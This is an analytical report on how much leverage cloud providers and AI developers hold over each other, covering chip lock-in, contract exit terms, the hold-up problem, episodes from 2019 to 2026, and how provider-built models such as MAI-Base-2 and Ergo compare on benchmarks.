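Engineers tune a model's code to each chip's memory and wiring, so moving it to another chip takes work, even though any AI chip can in principle run any model. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, while TPUs and Trainium each have their own software for turning a model into instructions. Training is the hardest part to move because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Engineers must also check that the model learns as well on the new chips, because chips round numbers slightly differently and the errors can build up.

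The law firm BCLP argues that tuning a family of models to one type of chip ties a developer to a supplier even without an exclusivity clause. Switching then takes "significant engineering effort" and may reduce performance, although less so for inference. This is the firm's judgement, and it includes no measurements. Anthropic's prospectus provides more direct evidence. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips, which it says took "years of significant investment". It does not give the cost or say how long moving a single model takes.

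Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on one type of chip and considers switching to another at the same price. Rewriting the code takes 300 engineers a year, at $1 million each, so it costs $300 million. If the model then gets 15% less work out of each dollar, the developer has to spend about $11.8 billion a year to get the same work done. The extra $1.8 billion is about six times the cost of the engineers, and it recurs every year until the engineers improve the code. A developer this large can afford the salaries. Time is the bigger problem, because a supplier's 90 days' notice is much shorter than the year the rewrite takes.

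Moving between two suppliers of the same chip is much quicker. When Anthropic announced its first SpaceX deal in May 2026, it expected to get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, and it already ran Claude on Nvidia hardware elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, near Memphis, was badly suited to training because it mixed several generations of chips. That mattered much less to Anthropic, which wanted the data centre for inference, where chips don't have to be synchronized as closely.

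Lock-in is weakest for inference on Nvidia chips, which many companies rent out, and strongest for training on a chip that one cloud controls. Anthropic has already done most of the work needed to use several chip families, which would be hard for a smaller developer to copy. OpenAI is at an earlier stage with Trainium.

### Can competing suppliers dictate terms?

There is a reasonable case that suppliers can't exploit a developer that buys from several of them. If Google raised its prices or neglected Anthropic's orders, Amazon and Microsoft would gladly take the next contract. A supplier known for exploiting its customers would also find it harder to sign new ones.

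Some suppliers need Anthropic at least as much as it needs them. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's own revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's contract as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale could hardly dictate anything to a customer whose orders are 23 times its revenue. But the argument is weakest for the three companies whose power is in question, because losing Anthropic's payments would barely reduce each company's total sales.

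The argument is also stronger over the long term than the short term. When Anthropic negotiates a contract for 2030, suppliers have years to build, so they compete for it. But if a supplier leaves next spring, a rival willing to build a data centre could not replace it for a year or more. Long contracts partly reduce this risk by fixing supply in advance, and they protect Anthropic from later demands if they also fix the price. Anthropic has not published its prices. With these contracts, it is exposed mainly on the compute it has not yet secured for the long term, which made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter.

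### SpaceXAI: renting from a direct rival

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and in May it agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which Musk had previously called "misanthropic". Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and been impressed, and that he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Willison quotes him comparing the deal to SpaceX launching satellites for its competitors "with fair terms and pricing".

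In the same post, Musk also claimed the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file the agreements, so outsiders can't check. If the condition exists, it has the same weakness as OpenAI's old AGI clause, because its effect depends on who decides whether the vague standard has been met, and Musk did not say who would decide.

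The ordinary exit terms matter more than a harm clause. After an initial period when neither side can cancel, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A harm clause would add something only if it applied during that initial period or let SpaceX act faster than 90 days. According to Gizmodo, Musk said the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". One likely reason is that SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back for Grok, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* suggested at the time.

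The two companies have expanded the arrangement so far. In June, the terms were $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, and either side could give notice after three months. By October, the full monthly rate was two and a half times as high, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. In July, Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

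Musk's financial interest is a better guide to what he will do than his promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out AI compute, and that Musk has warned this might be more profitable than developing new AI. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in rent if it took back Anthropic's chips and used them only for Grok. It would lose far less if another customer rented them, and Musk says Google wants more compute.

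SpaceX could also use the exit clause to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if compute became scarcer, for instance if newly elected governors slowed data centre construction, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same chips at two or three times the price. He thought Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue will fall if compute becomes plentiful and cheap, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

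Palihapitiya is right that suppliers have more bargaining power in a shortage, but he probably overestimates how much SpaceX could charge. At double the price, Anthropic's SpaceXAI bill would be about $74 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that for a while, but it would more likely keep part of the capacity, drop the rest and limit its customers' usage again, as it did in the spring of 2026.

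## Have cloud providers used their leverage, and what leverage do developers have?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have never publicly cut off a frontier developer's compute. Most of the pressure on record came from Microsoft, which usually got its way by refusing requests rather than by taking something away. Refusals attract less notice than cancelled contracts, but Microsoft's affected what OpenAI could buy and how OpenAI could reorganise.

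### November 2023: an offer to hire everyone

When OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to overrule it. But Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Semafor reported that it had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was due as cloud credits. Microsoft could have threatened to withhold the compute and the money. Withholding them would have hurt its own customers, who were using OpenAI's models through Azure and Copilot.

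Microsoft approached the staff instead. Within 24 hours it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's workforce, according to The American Bazaar. On 19 November, Nadella announced that the two men were joining Microsoft and promised to keep working with OpenAI's new leaders (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). Microsoft then offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI within days (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

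Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign believable. People who resign in protest normally give up a salary and a project, but these employees could have continued similar work at Microsoft, which had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's models. Nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, and the board could not replace them as it could a chief executive.

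The staff also had leverage over Microsoft. Nadella testified in 2026 that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. If they had joined Google, Microsoft would have kept its licence but lost the people who were improving the models.

Microsoft did not use the crisis to take control of OpenAI. Nadella demanded changes to OpenAI's governance during the crisis, according to Jones (2023) in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, and Microsoft got a non-voting board observer. By January 2024, Nadella was saying that he was "comfortable" with OpenAI's nonprofit structure and only wanted stability, according to Silicon UK's *Nadella Says Microsoft ‘Comfortable’ With OpenAI Governance*. He had less reason to ask for more by then, since most of the directors who had surprised him were gone.

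### 2024: too little compute

Altman's firing made Microsoft more cautious. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Altman had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more in the autumn of 2023, and that Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after the firing. OpenAI kept asking for money and compute through 2024 but got less than it wanted. Some of its employees complained that Microsoft would be to blame if a competitor built AGI first.

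As OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier, Microsoft could largely determine the size of OpenAI's next training run. In June 2024, Microsoft agreed to an exception that let OpenAI use about $10 billion of computing from Oracle. Oracle provided the machines, and Microsoft provided the software that ran on them. Seven months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft held back spare machines to weaken OpenAI. Its cloud was short of capacity for other customers too, so a general shortage seems a likelier explanation than a deliberate strategy. But Microsoft had to divide scarce chips between OpenAI, other Azure customers and its own products, and OpenAI could not go elsewhere without Microsoft's permission. The exclusive arrangement could therefore hold OpenAI back even if Microsoft did not intend it to.

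### 2025: the Windsurf purchase

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property would have covered Windsurf's technology after the purchase. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, which competes directly with Windsurf. Windsurf did not want Microsoft to get its technology, and OpenAI failed to persuade Microsoft to make an exception, according to Bloomberg.

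Microsoft's refusal was enough to stop OpenAI from buying Windsurf. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf expired in July 2025. The same day, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion that included a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of the business a few days later.

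Other disagreements may have contributed, so a waiver might not have saved the deal. It is also doubtful that Microsoft gained from keeping the coding product away from OpenAI, since it had a large financial interest in OpenAI and none in Google, where the team went. But the episode shows how a broad licence can restrict a developer's growth, because any company that competed with Microsoft had a reason not to sell itself to OpenAI.

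The one company that cut supply during this episode was a developer, Anthropic. In June 2025, after news of OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf came out, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic had little to lose because Windsurf was a small customer that a competitor planned to buy.

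### 2025: the price of consent

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure before SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025, and Microsoft could have let the deadline pass. The Financial Times reported in June that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030.

OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft. In the same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, and had considered asking federal regulators to review the contract while running a public campaign. OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a complaint.

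Carrying out either threat would have hurt the company that made it. Without SoftBank's money, OpenAI would have had less to spend on Azure, and Microsoft's claim on its future profits would have been worth less. An antitrust case would have taken years, and OpenAI had only six months. It would also have damaged relations with a supplier that OpenAI could not yet leave. The leaks were probably bargaining moves. The companies announced a preliminary agreement in September.

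Microsoft did very well out of the final terms. Its right of approval, acquired with a $1 billion investment in 2019, helped it obtain a stake of about 27%, a $250 billion order for Azure computing and rights to models built after AGI. OpenAI got its restructuring and an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal. The order cost OpenAI less than the headline figure suggests, because it would have bought a lot of computing from Azure anyway. Even so, this is the clearest case of a cloud provider using leverage to get better terms.

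### 2026: the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The most serious threat to a developer's compute came from the US government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

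Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the order would have required them to stop renting compute to Anthropic and reselling Claude if they wanted to keep their military contracts, and they probably could not have kept investing in Anthropic either. Anthropic had not yet signed with SpaceX, which is also a military contractor.

The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying the department's national security systems. Amodei said the notice covered Claude only when customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Fortune (2026).

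All three cloud providers read the designation narrowly. Google said it could still work with Anthropic on other projects, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Claude stayed available on services including Microsoft's AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

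Microsoft went further and asked the court in California to block the designation temporarily. Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued the government was using a policy meant for foreign adversaries against an American company in a contract dispute. Microsoft also had its own products to protect. GeekWire reports that its brief warned of "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" for companies that had built on Anthropic's models.

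The providers took some risk by continuing to deal with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that, until an injunction suspended Hegseth's order on 26 March, any company dealing with both Anthropic and the military was violating it. The court added that the department could have enforced the order quietly by not giving such companies new contracts. None of the providers used the order as a patriotic excuse to weaken a competitor in AI models.

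Amazon's response also shows the limits of this support. Amazon said it was helping defence customers "transition to alternatives running on AWS" (quoted in Spiegelstuff, 2026, a blog that reposted the news story). Amazon keeps a customer who replaces Claude with another model on AWS, even though Anthropic loses the sale.

The litigation has split because the government used two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that no law supported the ban on all commercial dealings.

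On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under the second statute, by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

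Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the designation. But the cloud providers kept selling Claude, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. If the ban had included compute, the government could have stopped most of Anthropic's work just by pressuring a few suppliers.

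### How much do the cloud providers depend on the developers?

The providers would now lose a lot by using their leverage harshly. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had earned a total of nearly $9.5 billion from its OpenAI relationship by March 2025, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Bishop's figure for the quarter to September 2026 alone is higher, at $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. An analysis of Microsoft's filings attributed around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI, according to Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026).

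Future orders are even more concentrated. A provider's backlog is the contracted revenue it has not yet earned.

| Provider | Developer | Share of the provider's order backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 45% of $625 billion, as Microsoft told investors in January 2026 |
| Amazon (cloud) | Anthropic | About 19% |
| Amazon (cloud) | OpenAI | Roughly 24% (estimate) |
| Google (cloud) | Anthropic | Not published; the commitment is at least $121.3 billion |

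If Anthropic's $110.0 billion is 19% of Amazon's backlog of contracted cloud sales, the whole backlog is about $580 billion. OpenAI's $138 billion would be 24% of that, or slightly less after subtracting what Amazon has already delivered. Together the two developers would account for more than two fifths of the backlog.

Amazon also has much paper wealth at stake in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings, including the notes, at $238.7 billion at the end of September, or about a third of its 2025 revenue. Alphabet's investments in all private companies total about 31% of its revenue, so its Anthropic stake can't exceed that share.

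These figures measure different kinds of dependence. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, Amazon would report an enormous loss but could still pay its staff and suppliers. Losing the orders could hurt more, because Amazon is spending cash on data centres to fill them. Even then, Amazon and Microsoft would keep most of their current revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic could not serve their customers without compute, so a complete break would hurt either developer far more than it would hurt any of its cloud providers.

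### The hold-up problem

Companies in this position face what economists call the hold-up problem. If one company makes an investment that would be worth much less with any other partner, its current partner can demand better terms once the money is spent. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in a 1978 article, where they used the problem to explain why companies buy their suppliers or sign long contracts with them.

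Suppose a provider can build a data centre for a developer at a cost of $20 billion, and other builders would charge the developer $26 billion for the same capacity. The provider and developer agree on $24 billion but sign no contract. This example ignores running costs. The table shows how the range of possible prices changes once the data centre is built.

| | Lowest price the provider would accept | Highest price the developer would pay |
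|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $20 billion, its cost | $26 billion, the price elsewhere |
| After construction, if compute is scarce | $26 billion, which another customer would pay | $41 billion |
| After construction, if compute is plentiful | $12 billion, which another customer would pay | $13 billion |

In the second row, the developer could still get capacity elsewhere for $26 billion, but it would have to wait a year and lose $15 billion in profit. It would therefore pay up to $41 billion to stay with the provider. The provider can abandon their handshake agreement and ask for up to $17 billion more than the agreed price.

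In the third row, other clouds have idle machines. The developer can move for $12 billion plus $1 billion to adapt its software, so it will not pay its current provider more than $13 billion. The provider has already spent $20 billion and cannot get it back by refusing. It loses $7 billion on the project if it accepts $13 billion, but it would lose more by renting to someone else for $12 billion.

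A provider that foresees the situation in the third row will ask for a minimum commitment before it builds. A developer that foresees the situation in the second row will want a fixed price and a long term. Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon protect both sides in this way, if they fix prices, but its SpaceXAI deal gives them little of this protection.

The problem is worst when an investment is useful with only one partner. A provider can rent Nvidia chips to many customers, so it risks less by buying them. Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to rent to other customers, and the software Anthropic has written for them is of little use on other chips. Each company could therefore hurt the other after the investment, and the risk of retaliation gives each a reason not to start.

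Owning shares in a developer gives a cloud provider only a weak incentive not to use its leverage over that developer. If Amazon used a shortage to extract an extra $10 billion from Anthropic, it would bear only about $1.5 billion of the cost through its 14.6% stake. Amazon's reputation with OpenAI and other customers is a better reason for restraint.

Contracts cannot remove the problem entirely. They may be unclear about products that nobody foresaw at signing, as in the dispute over OpenAI's sales through Amazon. They are also worth no more than the customer can pay. Suppose OpenAI told Microsoft that it could afford only $150 billion of its $250 billion order. Microsoft could sue, but a lawsuit might bankrupt its largest AI customer and leave it with half-empty data centres. If Microsoft had not yet built the data centres, it could cancel them and lose little. If it had, it would probably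 negotiate. A developer's financial weakness can therefore give it leverage, but using that leverage is dangerous because the developer's shareholders could lose everything if the provider refused to negotiate.

### Who had the stronger position in 2019, 2023 and 2026?

Microsoft clearly had more leverage than OpenAI in 2019, because OpenAI needed money and computing and had little revenue. Windows Central reports that Nadella has said "no one else was willing" to bet on OpenAI. He has an interest in saying so, but the terms support his claim, since Microsoft's $1 billion made it the exclusive cloud provider and got it a veto over OpenAI's structure.

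By April 2022 Nadella was worried about the opposite outcome. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, but Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers and eventually became far more valuable than IBM.

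In 2023 Microsoft still had the stronger position against OpenAI as a company, because OpenAI could not buy compute from anybody else. But Microsoft's products now relied on OpenAI's models, and the November crisis over Altman's firing showed that those models depended on a few hundred people who could leave. Altman and the staff arguably had more power that weekend than Microsoft or the board. Anthropic was in a weaker position than OpenAI at the time because it had much less revenue, though it could at least use the competition between Amazon and Google to seek better terms.

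In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have more leverage than cloud providers in negotiations over selling and licensing their models, because customers want those models on every cloud. Microsoft threatened to sue over the Amazon deal but still lost its exclusive rights. However, suppliers have more leverage when a developer needs additional compute within a few months, because little spare capacity is available.

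Cloud providers and developers now have roughly equal leverage over long-term contracts, a large gain for the developers since 2019. A cloud provider would survive a complete break with OpenAI or Anthropic more easily than the developer would, but it would lose so much revenue and paper wealth that the developer has little reason to believe a threat to end the relationship. This protection depends on the developers continuing to grow. If their revenue stalled and investors stopped funding them, they would have to ask the cloud providers for easier payment terms, and the providers could ask for voting rights, exclusivity or technology in return.

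## Could the cloud providers build frontier AI without their partners?

A cloud provider counts as an independent competitor (a "pole") only if it could pursue frontier AI without another competitor's consent. Google already does. Microsoft has trained a model that comes close to one OpenAI has since replaced, and Amazon's best model is about a generation behind the current leaders. Both companies have plenty of compute, so most of the gap must have other causes.

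### Google

Google owns DeepMind, designs the TPUs that Gemini trains on and runs the data centres. If Anthropic took its business elsewhere, Google would lose revenue but have more TPUs for Gemini.

About half of Google's compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Gemini. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. DeepMind may therefore have had no more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Google can change how it divides its compute without negotiating with anyone.

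### Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI

Microsoft could not legally try to match OpenAI until October 2025. When Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI, the contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, measured in computing operations. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he told Fortune (2025).

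The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models still had to stay under certain compute thresholds. The companies said only that the thresholds were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

It is unclear whether the compute thresholds still apply. Microsoft's announcement of the April 2026 amendment did not mention them, and they referred to a declaration of AGI, which now has little purpose in the contract. If they do apply, they could matter. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier models would pass a hypothetical threshold of ten times the largest training run of October 2025 in about a year and a half.

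Microsoft can avoid the limit by not using OpenAI's technology. When it released a reasoning model in June 2026, it said that it does not "distill from other labs", which would mean training its models on the outputs of theirs (Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026)). It is harder for Microsoft to keep OpenAI's confidential methods out of its own work, because a researcher who has read how OpenAI solved a problem can't forget it.

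### How good are Microsoft's models?

Microsoft had trained a large model under the old contract. The model used about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes. Its successor, MAI-Base-1, used 8,192 of the newer GB200 chips.

In November 2025 Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team at Microsoft. The team's first public models, released in April 2026, handled speech and images, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July Microsoft was using its own models for some features that had run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In an August interview, Ali Farhadi, who leads the team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*).

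Microsoft announced its most ambitious result, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It is a base model, meaning that it has been trained to predict text but not yet to work as a useful assistant or agent. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). He based the comparison on Microsoft's private technical information about OpenAI's models.

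Five weeks later he made a more modest claim, this time with a number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories all report a measure called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in a test set, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, and that Suleyman called this "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

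With natural logarithms, a score of 0.819 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of 44%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. Microsoft has therefore closed at most about five sixths of the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's newest models. Closing the rest may take a lot of compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI laboratory Magic, reports a similar measure on code, where three successive tenfold increases in compute improved the score by 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008.

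For finished products, Microsoft mostly advertises price. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026), published in November, says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. It claims an outright win over GPT-6 Astra only on a security benchmark. Such percentages depend heavily on the test, as Amazon's results show, so a score of 96% does not necessarily mean that two models are nearly equal.

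### Amazon: from Nova to Ergo

No contract prevented Amazon from building its own frontier models. In December 2024, it launched its Nova models and opened a San Francisco laboratory for AI agents, led by David Luan, former head of the start-up Adept. A year later, Amazon (2025) announced four Nova 2 models. According to labindex, a directory of AI laboratories, that month the company also replaced Rohit Prasad, formerly head of Alexa's AI, as leader of its AGI group with Peter DeSantis, who also took charge of Amazon's chips.

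By July 2026, Amazon had shut its AGI Lab and was winding down most of the Nova line, including its top model, Premier. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to a group called Frontier Model Research, led by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel.

The group released its first large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which anyone can download. The table shows some of the scores Amazon (2026) published. Fable and Opus are Anthropic's models, GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's, Kimi is from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Muse Spark Open is Meta's.

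| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 11.1 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 2.3 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
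| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo reaches 104% of Opus 5.5's score on DeepSWE but 34% on the very long tasks. DeepSWE no longer distinguishes between the best models, so a developer that reported only that test would look level with the frontier. Microsoft's 96% could likewise overstate how close it is to the frontier.

Amazon found that Ergo beat the leaders' previous models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on Amazon's private software tasks, which supports calling it a generation behind. The Agent Arena Index, an outside ranking, is less favorable. It puts Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall on agent tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), though such a list can include several models from one company.

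Amazon may not be trying to build the leading model. Analysts quoted in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) saw Ergo as a bet on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester said it "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon can already sell Claude to customers who want the best model.

### Who has the compute?

Epoch AI's estimates, published in May 2026, are for the end of 2025. They measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

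| Company | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (uses) | About 1.7 | 10–15% |
| Anthropic (uses) | 1 or more | 15–20% together with OpenAI |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (uses) | 0.6–0.7 | – |
| Google (owns) | About 5, of which 4 in operation | About a quarter |
| Meta (owns) | 2.3, including chips not yet installed | About 10% |
| World | About 20 sold, 12–16 in operation | 100% |

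The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power each type needs and a guess at the mix of types. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending by plausible rental prices gave a similar answer. The figure for Anthropic rests partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, its competitor, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts.

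The world total is less certain, because it is estimated from chip sales and nobody knows how many of the chips sold were still waiting to be installed. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 16 million H100-equivalents were running and OpenAI used 11% of them; if they take two quarters, 12 million were running and OpenAI used 14%. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also leave out the chips on which cloud providers run the two companies' models for their own customers. Including those chips might add about 25% to each estimate.

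OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If both developers quadrupled their compute in 2026 and the world's tripled again, they would end the year with 20% to 27% of the total.

### Could the rest be moved to training?

Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute (those in the table) used less than half of the world's supply. The rest is used for recommending videos, choosing advertisements, running open and second-tier language models, generating images and audio, and work in biology and robotics. Epoch AI's newsletter does not estimate how much Microsoft's and Amazon's own model teams use.

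Training one base model takes a small share of this compute. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Each GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the run used the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, or a little over 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI needed four times as much for its own model, a run of the same length would still have taken less than a tenth of its compute. Developers need most of their chips for experiments, later stages of training and serving users.

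A provider could therefore free enough chips for one run within weeks, but matching everything OpenAI does would take much longer. Customers have reserved much of the capacity for years, and the largest of these customers are OpenAI at Microsoft and Anthropic at Amazon. Chips that serve advertisements may be old, or spread over many sites without the fast connections that training needs. Diverting them to training would also reduce advertising revenue.

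New chips are easier to redirect. When the world's compute triples in a year, two thirds of the stock at the end of that year is new. If a provider grows at that rate and gives its own researchers a fifth of everything it installs, they will have 13% of its total compute after a year, even if they started with none and the provider took no chips from customers. Installation need not slow this down much, since the cloud company CoreWeave had cut the time from delivery to use from about three months to a few weeks by late 2025.

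### Meta as a test

In the keynote transcript in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, claims that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." Meta is the best available test of whether compute is enough, because it has a great deal of compute, money from advertising and no frontier partner. At the end of 2025, it owned more compute than OpenAI rented. It had also offered top researchers enormous pay and promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

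The results so far are poor. Muse Spark Open trails Ergo on every test in the table and scores 2.3 on FrontierML, where the three leading models score between 43 and 58. Amazon ran most of these tests and has an interest in the outcome, but Muse Spark Open is also well behind on an independent leaderboard for office automation, where it scored 49.7 against 76.4 for Fable 5.2. Moonshot, which has far less compute than Meta, scored 73.3.

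This test is imperfect because Muse Spark Open is a model Meta gives away, and the company may have a stronger one that it keeps closed. Meta's AI researchers also had to share its chips with its recommendation systems. An outside estimate from mid-2025 divided the compute about equally between the two, which would have left the laboratory with less than OpenAI. And Meta only made frontier AI its priority in late 2025. Its record therefore does not refute Suleyman's theory, but it counts against the idea that a company can turn a large stock of chips into a leading model within a year.

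### What compute and a licence cannot supply

The cloud providers' most obvious shortage is research staff. Microsoft has been hiring researchers, including Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. It produced a competitive base model within a year of its contractual ban ending, so the shortage can be overcome. Amazon was free to build its own models for two years longer than Microsoft took, and spent part of that extra time building a group that it then closed.

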